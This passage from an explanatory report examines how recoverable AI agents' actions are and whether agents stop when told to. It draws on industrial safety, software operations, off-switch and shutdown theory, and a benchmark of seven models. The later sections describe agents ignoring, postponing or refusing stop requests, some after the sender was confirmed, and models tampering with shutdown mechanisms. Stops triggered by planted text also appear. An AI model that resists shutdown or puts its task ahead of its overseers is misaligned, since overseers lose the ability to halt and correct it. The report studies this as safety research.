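The study also classified each call separately, so it could miss harm caused by a combination of actions. For example, an agent might delete a file that has a backup, then clear out old backups an hour later to save space. Each action might pass as recoverable by itself, but together they destroy the file. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the classification with access to the context of each call but little information about the customer's wider systems. Some calls may have been simulations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering,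 where people can usually test and review work before they release it, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher in fields such as finance or customer service.

The product has changed since the approval figures were collected. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that Anthropic planned to switch Pro, Max and Team users to "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier (software that judges whether an action looks dangerous) takes over much of the approving. We can therefore no longer infer from a session without manual approval that the user chose to work that way.

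Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar mode, and its makers report that the software interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode. This figure isn't comparable to the 9% from Claude Code, which measures how often people interrupted the agent.

### Taking back work after handing it over

Lisanne Bainbridge described the central problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose skill at work they no longer do, but the situations in which they must take over are likely to be unusual and to require more skill than normal operation did. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment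 in training.

The online shop would have the same problem with the one engineer who can read the agent's log. If the agent works well for two years, that engineer will get no practice at repairs in that time, and a replacement might never have done one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also made people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. AI agents are past that point, since they select actions and carry them out.

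Those experiments mostly captured people losing track of a situation, which can happen within an hour. The loss of skill Bainbridge described takes longer, so the meta-analysis is weaker evidence for it. The experiments also predate today's agents, which can explain what they have been doing when asked. Those explanations might help a person catch up, or make it harder if they are misleading.

Distraction contributes a good deal to people missing automation's failures. Lee and See describe experiments in which people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks, and whose automation was highly reliable, missed many more. Researchers got the same results with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Most people who delegate work to an agent do so to get on with something else, so they are likely to be in the same position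 as the second group.

Requiring approval for every action is one way to keep people involved, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The paper also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

Anthropic justified its new default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) partly by the fact that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. Hyrax, a software site, reports stronger evidence from a test with dangerous commands, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands,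 or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of individual prompts. People may read a plan properly because it arrives once and describes the whole job. The students who wanted to approve OpenClaw's e-mails were reacting to a single message, and might have paid less attention by the fiftieth.

People can also check an agent's work carefully and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but none of this produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied considerably from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same. An override is of little use to people who are just as confident in defective work as in sound work. The paper concludes that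 people need help recognizing when the evidence they have cannot support a conclusion.

It is still uncertain how far these results apply to everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most oversight research uses artificial checking tasks or is largely theoretical, and that studies of real settings are only beginning.

Some evidence suggests that a little practice helps. In another experiment that Lee and See review, people in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing other jobs. Those who took the monitoring back for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting later failures than those who left it automated throughout. The shop could try something similar by having staff merge a batch of records by hand every week. But ten minutes of practice at spotting errors would not maintain anyone's skill at repairing a database,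 so the engineer would need to rehearse that separately.

### Does an undo button make people careless?

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when something offers protection. The best-known case for it, Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that the rules had not reduced road deaths. But Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that wearing seat belts did reduce deaths, and found no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving.

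A user with an undo button could plausibly write vaguer instructions, grant wider permissions or skip the final check. The evidence that this happens with AI agents is weak, because none of the studies of agents described here gave one group an undo button and withheld it from another. In the monitoring experiments, people watched less closely because the automation was reliable and they were busy, not because they could undo its actions. Experienced Claude Code users gave up approvals but interrupted more, which does not look like simple neglect. Their behaviour doesn't show the effect of undo either, since nobody varied what they could reverse.

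Checking less can also be sensible. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that operators who monitor imperfectly may be striking a reasonable balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure. Suppose that checking one of the shop's merges takes 30 seconds and always reveals any error, and that one merge in 100 is wrong. If staff notice every wrong merge later and can undo it in five minutes, undoing errors takes an average of three seconds per merge, so checking every merge would waste the shop's time.

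But suppose half of the wrong merges go unnoticed until they have caused two hours of trouble with lost parcels and angry customers. Leaving a merge unchecked then wastes about 38 seconds on average, and checking is worthwhile again. The undo button works equally well in both cases, but here people find fewer of the errors in time to use it. A person who feels protected by the button may not consider that.

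The greater danger may come from an undo function that covers less than people assume. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust it only slightly as when they could adjust it more. If users of agents are similar, they might check as little with an undo that restores only files as with one that also restores databases and permissions. An experiment could test this by giving three groups the same agent with the same planted errors. One group would have no undo, one a full undo, and one an undo that covers only part of the agent's work. If the last two groups checked equally little, the people with the partial undo would be taking risks they had not noticed.

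## What have software operations and hazardous industries learned about relying on recovery?

Operators of large websites and chemical plants have relied on recovery for decades. Website operators change their software more often because they can recover quickly. Chemical plants are stricter. Their engineers estimate how often an emergency stop will fail, and they don't count it as protection if the fault it guards against could also disable it. An online shop could learn from both when deciding how much to let its AI agent do.

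### Repairing faster instead of failing less

Recovery-oriented computing, a Stanford and Berkeley research project in the early 2000s, assumed that large computer systems will always fail. Armando Fox, who led it with David Patterson, described hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". In *Embracing Failure* (2001), Brown and Patterson had already argued that designers of internet servers should concentrate on recovery and repair. In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), Patterson, Brown and colleagues complained that computers had become about 10,000 times faster in twenty years but still crashed and froze all the time.

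The argument for repair starts from the usual formula for availability, the share of time a system is working:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or 99.0%. Doubling the time between failures to 2,000 hours raises availability to 99.5%. Halving the repair time to 5 hours has exactly the same effect.

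Repair time is often easier to improve than failure frequency. A team can cause a failure on purpose and time the repair in an afternoon, but it may need months to find out whether failures have become half as common. A faster restart also helps after faults that nobody predicted, while fixing a bug prevents only the failures caused by that bug.

Fox argues in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a summary of the project, that recovery should also waste so little time that it can be used even when the alarm may be false. Suppose a fault will lose 200 minutes of work if nobody stops it. If a restart takes one minute, it is worth restarting whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. If a restart loses 180 minutes of work, the chance has to be above 90%. It is therefore much easier to justify stopping an agent on suspicion if it can pause and resume without losing its place.

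The project also worked on undo for system operators. Stanford's student guide *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003) points out that word processors had an undo command, while operators, whose mistakes could affect thousands of people, usually had none. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail server with undo. An operator could rewind the server to before a mistake, correct the mistake, and then replay the messages and user actions that had come in since. The online shop had no way to replay later activity, so its engineers had to undo the merges one at a time.

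Availability is a poor measure of harm, even for systems that stop when they fail. Food in a warehouse will probably be fine if the cooling fails sixty times for ten minutes each, but it may spoil if the cooling fails once for ten hours, even though the total downtime is the same.

### How fast recovery lets teams release more often

Site reliability engineering, Google's widely copied way of running online services, includes three practices that let developers make frequent changes without first proving each one safe. A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to the rest only if nothing looks wrong. Rollback returns the service to the previous version. An error budget is the amount of failure that the service's reliability target allows.

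A target of 99.9% over 30 days leaves 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes. While some of this budget remains, developers can keep releasing new features. Once they have spent it, they stop and work on reliability instead. The number of bad releases they can afford depends heavily on recovery:

| Effect of a bad release | Budget used | Bad releases per month |
|---|---|---|
| All users, for 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 |
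| All users, for 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 |
| 5% of users, for 4 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 216 |

The developers in the last row are no better at writing code than those in the first, but they can make over a hundred times as many mistakes because each one affects fewer people for less time. This is probably the clearest existing example of recoverability justifying more freedom to act.

The calculation only works if rolling back ends the harm. Rollback replaces code but not data, so if a new version has spent four minutes writing wrong prices to a database, the old version will keep displaying them. A staged release also catches only the faults that show up early. If the shop had first let its agent merge 5% of its customer records, the log would have shown the same long run of successful edits.

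An error budget also doesn't limit how bad a single failure can be. A service allowed 43 minutes of downtime can still go down for six hours. Developers are then supposed to stop releasing, which is sensible but comes after the damage.

### What AI has changed for software teams

Many teams take much longer than four minutes to recover. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google's DORA research group, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Only 21.3% said they generally restored service within an hour of a harmful change, and 56.5% said they did so within a day. About 6% said they needed more than a month.

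People who used AI more reported faster software delivery but also more instability, meaning more releases that needed urgent fixes and more unplanned work. DORA tested whether this instability did less harm to product performance and other outcomes where AI use was higher and found no evidence that it did, although that might be expected if teams that release faster can also fix things faster.

Rollback did seem to help. Among people who used it more often, AI use was associated with a larger improvement in team performance. DORA describes rollback as a safety net that lets developers experiment, though rollback did not directly reduce instability. The report's foreword also mentions AI tools deleting live data, which rolling back code will not restore.

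DORA found a similar pattern with internal platforms, the shared tools a company's developers use to build and release software. Better platforms were associated with better performance and slightly more instability. DORA suggests this may be risk compensation, because teams that can recover quickly and easily experiment more and accept more minor failures. (The report originally had "stability" here, which DORA later corrected to "instability".) This is a plausible example of people taking more risks because they can undo the results, but DORA inferred it from correlations in a survey and did not observe anyone becoming less careful. The survey is also weak evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode where it worked without direct oversight.

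Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, explains that DORA used to treat recovery time and the share of failed changes as two measures of stability. In 2024 it grouped recovery time with the measures of speed instead, because the share of failed changes did not vary with the other measures. This suggests that the teams that recover quickly are often not the teams that fail least, so recoverability may be separate from reliability.

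A worked example in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) shows how the two combine. A company makes 50 releases a year, 5% of them fail, each failure takes four hours to fix, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. After adopting AI it makes 56 releases a year, and 6% fail:

before: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

after: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

DORA calls such costs an "instability tax". The figures are only illustrative and are based on a fixed recovery time of four hours. If the company cut recovery time to just under three hours, the extra $344,000 would disappear.

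Some companies are already adjusting in this way. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls and make changes to rollback capacity as well as testing and monitoring.

### Why average recovery times mislead

Average recovery time can be adequate for estimating a yearly cost, but it is a much worse measure of whether a team is getting better at recovery, because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long.

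Suppose a company has ten incidents in a month. Nine last ten minutes and one lasts 15 hours. The average is 99 minutes, although no incident lasted close to that time. If the company halves the length of the nine short incidents, the average falls only to 94.5 minutes. If it changes nothing and has no long incident the next month, the average falls to ten minutes and the team appears to have improved about tenfold.

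In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Google engineer Davidovič showed that real incident records have this problem. He took records from three companies, split each company's incidents at random into two groups, and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. He simulated this many times. In roughly 20% to 40% of the runs, depending on the company, the group with the shortened incidents still had the longer average recovery time. He concluded that average recovery times are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

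The three companies had between 350 and 2,186 incidents each, so most organizations would have even less data. Nash (2022), who runs a public collection of incident reports called the VOID, found similarly skewed durations there. She also warns that two incidents of the same length can differ greatly in how much they surprised the people handling them.

An average halt time of three minutes could hide one halt in twenty that takes an hour. The stop failure rate avoids this problem because it counts the halts that come too late.

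### Emergency stops in chemical plants

Refineries and chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, each a set of sensors, a controller, and valves or switches that shuts equipment down when something such as pressure passes a limit. Such a system may do nothing for years, so engineers have long rated it by its stop failure rate, or probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. International standards sort these systems into levels. At the lowest level, a stop may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

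A broken stop usually gives no sign of being broken, so its rating depends on how often people test it. For a simple system with one valve, engineers use this approximation:

probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests / 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault will on average have existed for half the time between tests. If a valve sticks once in 50 years and the plant tests it every year, the probability that it is stuck when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. Testing the same valve every five years raises that probability to 5%. Engineers call these checks proof tests.

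A proof test can disable the safety device it is meant to check. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. The tank overflowed, and the fuel exploded. British regulators found that the people who installed and operated the switch had not understood that its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position.

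The stop also has to act within what engineers call the process safety time, which runs from the fault to the accident that would follow if nothing intervened. Sensing the problem, deciding to act and closing the valve must all fit within that time, preferably with a wide margin. If the online shop could cope with 400 wrong merges, it would have ten minutes at its agent's rate of 40 a minute. Halting the agent took only five minutes, but noticing the problem and deciding what to do had already taken 65.

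A system's parts may also need to stop in a particular order. *The Law of Stop* distinguishes the simple stop of an escalator from the "sequenced shutdown" of a process plant. Cutting all of a plant's power at once could stop the pumps that cool a hot reactor. Similarly, if an agent moving money between accounts is halted after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the records will be wrong.

Even a simple stop button works only if somebody presses it, and the button's failure rate doesn't measure whether anybody will. The same article describes a man who became caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

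Plants usually have several layers of protection, and engineers multiply the layers' failure probabilities only if the layers are independent. Two stops that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. But suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or the same technician making the same mistake twice:

chance that both fail ≈ (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

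That is about once in 900 demands, so the second stop adds far less protection than it appears to. For the same reason, a layer doesn't count as protection if the fault it guards against would disable it. Stop commands that an AI agent has to carry out itself and backups it can delete therefore don't count as protection against that agent's faults.

The comparison with AI agents has limits. Valve failure rates come from long experience with many similar valves, whereas an agent's model, tools and permissions can change in a week. Showing that a failure rate is as low as one in 1,000 also takes a great many tests. Unlike a valve, an agent might look for ways around a shutdown, and that behavior alone could defeat two apparently unrelated stops.

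### How a rollback made things worse at Knight Capital

In the days before 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, installed new trading software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old, unused trading function, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the server began sending orders and did not register that the market had already filled them.

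In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The trading system kept running throughout, so a measure of its availability would have shown nothing wrong.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. The firm also had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

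In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new software on the seven servers where it was working correctly. This reactivated the old function on those servers too, and the problem spread.

The lesson is to halt first and diagnose afterwards. A rollback is itself a change, and it can do harm if the people making it are wrong about the cause. Cutting the servers off from the market would have interrupted service to customers, but it would have worked whatever the cause was. The shop's equivalent would be to withdraw the agent's database access before working out why it was merging the wrong people's records.

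### The CrowdStrike update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that used its software. According to the company's review of the incident, it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then the file had reached about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and was crashing them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

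Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. Many crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand, in some cases after finding the key to an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file just over an hour after releasing it. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the release.

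CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its software in stages, but it had not done so with this type of file and promised to start. If the file had gone to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would still have crashed, but far fewer computers would have needed repair.

Repair was slow because the failure had disabled the usual means of repairing it. A company that wants to know how quickly it can recover from its agent's mistakes should test repair with the affected systems disabled. For example, if its engineers need the company network to reach the backups, they have to test without the network to learn how long recovery would take after the agent had broken it.

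### Counting on pilots to recover

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated the software repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and promptly correct it using procedures they already knew. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", in effect counting the pilots' recovery as a layer of protection.

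Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the aircraft's unwanted movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, the same faulty reading also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, and the pilots had to make sense of all this at once. The pilots weren't an independent layer of protection, because the fault they had to recover from also made recovery harder.

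The safety board compared the two accident flights with a third, whose crew had the same problem and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

A recovery should count only if people have managed it under realistic conditions, including the confusion the failure would cause. If the shop's manager knew in advance that a drill was about the agent merging the wrong customer records, she might stop the agent in five minutes and conclude that the shop was well prepared. A better drill would begin with a phone call from a customer whose order confirmation had gone to his mother.

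## Will an AI agent stop when it is told to?

An AI agent will usually stop when it is told to. In a large test from October 2026, seven AI models stopped in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of task. In a chemical plant, an emergency stop with that record would get the lowest safety rating.

An agent that keeps working after being told to stop may think the request is fake. This suspicion is reasonable if, for example, the request appears on a web page the agent is reading. An agent may also accept that the request is genuine but continue because it puts its task first or values its own continued operation. A way to check who sent the request should help if the agent is suspicious, but it won't change the behaviour of an agent that already believes the request is genuine.

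### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their model, a robot wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which:

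act at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

propose and wait = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it waits or not. It also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then:

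propose and wait = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4. With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 95% sure of its action will bypass a human who errs more than 5% of the time, and a robot that is completely sure will bypass any human who errs at all. This is true even if the robot's confidence is misplaced. If the online shop's agent reasoned this way and was 99% sure that a shared surname and address meant a duplicate, it would not wait for a manager who misjudged 2% of merges.

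An agent is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning makes an overconfident agent hard to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) found that a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational human if it is too certain what that human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that, when the human's reasoning is imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

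An agent with no idea what people want is of little use, so designers can't solve the problem by making it unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn this elsewhere might have less reason to wait. Today's language-model agents aren't built to reason like this robot. The game helps explain when deferring makes sense, but it doesn't predict how often a particular agent will stop.

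### What agents learn from interruptions

Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside. Another robot might learn to avoid interruptions by disabling its stop button.

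Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns, so that in the long run it behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, has this property because it scores each step by the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent does take next, even if a person forced it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but that a small change to its formula makes it safely interruptible.

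The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so they allow some presses of the button to have no effect early in training, which is a drawback in a safety device. The results also may not apply to current agents. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models by trial and error, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods with Sarsa as unsafe to interrupt unless modified.

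### The shutdown problem

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers a trained agent that understands it has a shutdown button and can influence whether anyone presses it. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

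Thornley proved three theorems about why this is difficult. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will give up more.

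These results assume certain conditions. Thorstad counts six assumptions behind the first theorem, including that the agent plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. An agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one of the conditions, so Thornley looks for a solution among them. At first glance, he found none that a useful agent could clearly do without and that would clearly help if dropped.

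### How often agents stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested how current models respond when told to stop. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and had a model respond. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for confirmation that the request came from its operator.

They tested seven models on 150 tasks, 50 from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). In each task, they inserted each of six kinds of request at each of ten points, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 evaluations. The requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the computing resources,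 a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget (its allowance of text to process).

Terminal-Bench 2 had the most non-compliance overall, at 3.6%, compared with 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The rates for each model, in per cent, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
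| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures slightly understate the failures. They count replies that postponed or refused the stop or continued the task, but leave out replies that did none of these but also didn't stop, such as empty or garbled ones. Someone waiting for an agent to stop would probably count those as failures too. With them included, the failure rates were 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%.

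A model's average can also hide a high non-compliance rate on one type of request. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-incident requests on Terminal-Bench 2, but only 2.3% of the task cancellations. Task cancellations had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three task sets, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves the agent nothing to finish.

### Why some agents carried on

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave. The most common categories, as percentages of the replies the model sorted, were:

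| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the task ahead of the request | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| Doubts that the request is genuine | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| Says the work is almost done | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

In many of the failures, the agents gave suspicion or unfinished work as their reason. Some treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look like mistakes in using the controls, since in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop and then selected the wrong command.

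None of the categories covered an agent's wish to keep itself running, so any reply that gave this reason would have fallen under "other". An agent's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour. The study therefore does not show how common self-preservation is.

Agents did not always comply, even after the sender was confirmed. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

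A short delay can be sensible if an agent is halfway through something like a bank transfer. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to build an agent that prepares for an announced interruption without resisting it. But the agents in this test were told to stop immediately, and an operator who wants an agent to tidy up first can say so.

On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, most non-compliant agents issued the next command without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that checked only for refusals and postponements would have missed 83% of the non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified and 71% on Terminal-Bench 2.

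### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent can also stop when it shouldn't. Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's emergency halt request in data, such as spreadsheets and code files, that agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. A company whose agent did this could lose a night's work because a file contained a halt request.

In these runs, the agents had no way to check the sender. The team also sent requests from the operator under the same conditions. The table compares failures to stop on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without a check. It counts every reply in which the agent did not stop, so the figures with a check are higher than the non-compliance rates above.

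| Model | Failed to stop, with a check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

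Biyani and colleagues report that Fable 5's non-compliance rose from 0% to 23.0% without the check. This overstates the difference, because they counted replies with no decision as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. Counting them in both conditions gives a rise from 6.1% to 23.0%, which is still large. Much of the rise came from the budget warning, which Fable 5 failed to comply with 70% of the time. DeepSeek stopped more often without the check, possibly because the check's extra instructions gave it more ways to answer in the wrong format.

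Without a check on who sent a message, the models that best obeyed their operator were often the easiest for an outsider to stop. An agent that sees the same words from both has to guess who sent them. If it believes every such message, anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it, but if it believes none, its operator can't. Some of the apparent disobedience may have been good judgement, because on Terminal-Bench 2 the operator's requests were attached to command output, where a careful agent should be wary of instructions.

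Authentication gives the agent a better basis for deciding. In the main test, the operator signed each request with a secret key that the agent already knew how to recognize. The agent could have the controlling software check the signature, which someone without the key could not have forged. Orseau and Armstrong had already suggested a digitally signed message as one way to trigger an interruption, because they wanted agents to be interruptible only in ways their designers had specified.

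It is unclear how much the signature itself helped. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's non-compliance was 1.8% after a confirmed signature and 28.7% without one, but Qwen chose when to request a check and may have done so mainly when it was already likely to stop. The team also told agents in the main test's instructions to expect a trusted operator, which could have helped by itself. The team planted false requests only in the runs without a check, so the study does not show how many false stops a signature would prevent.

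Another difficulty with signatures is that the first person to notice a problem may not have the key. In the shop, that person was the clerk who answered the phone. If an agent can easily resume its work, it could reasonably pause on an unsigned request from staff and wait for someone with the key to confirm it. An outsider who could trigger many pauses would still be a nuisance.

### What replayed histories cannot show

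The ShutdownMod agents were continuing recorded work, and the test software blocked any further commands, so a model could correctly select "stop" without any running process having to end. The formal model in *Human Control* (2023) separates the decision to obey from the ability to shut down, which an agent may lack because of other agents it created earlier. The shop's agent had the same kind of problem when its batch job kept merging customers after the main program had stopped, but a replay would have recorded a success.

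The test also began when the request to stop arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have had a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues point to an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The agents in ShutdownMod had no access to such a mechanism. Their goals also came from their instructions, and an agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

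Agents may behave better if they recognize a test. Two other AI models estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary work, although these scores do not measure whether the tested agents themselves recognized a test.

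All three task sets involve software, and results on one were a poor predictor of results on another. In a smaller comparison of 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, without a signature check, Fable 5 complied with all 50 plain instructions to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, also without a check, it failed to comply with 28% of such instructions. A company has to test its agent on its own work to find out whether the agent will stop when told to. A stop imposed from outside, for example by withdrawing the agent's credentials, does not depend on the agent's compliance.

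### Changing an agent's course

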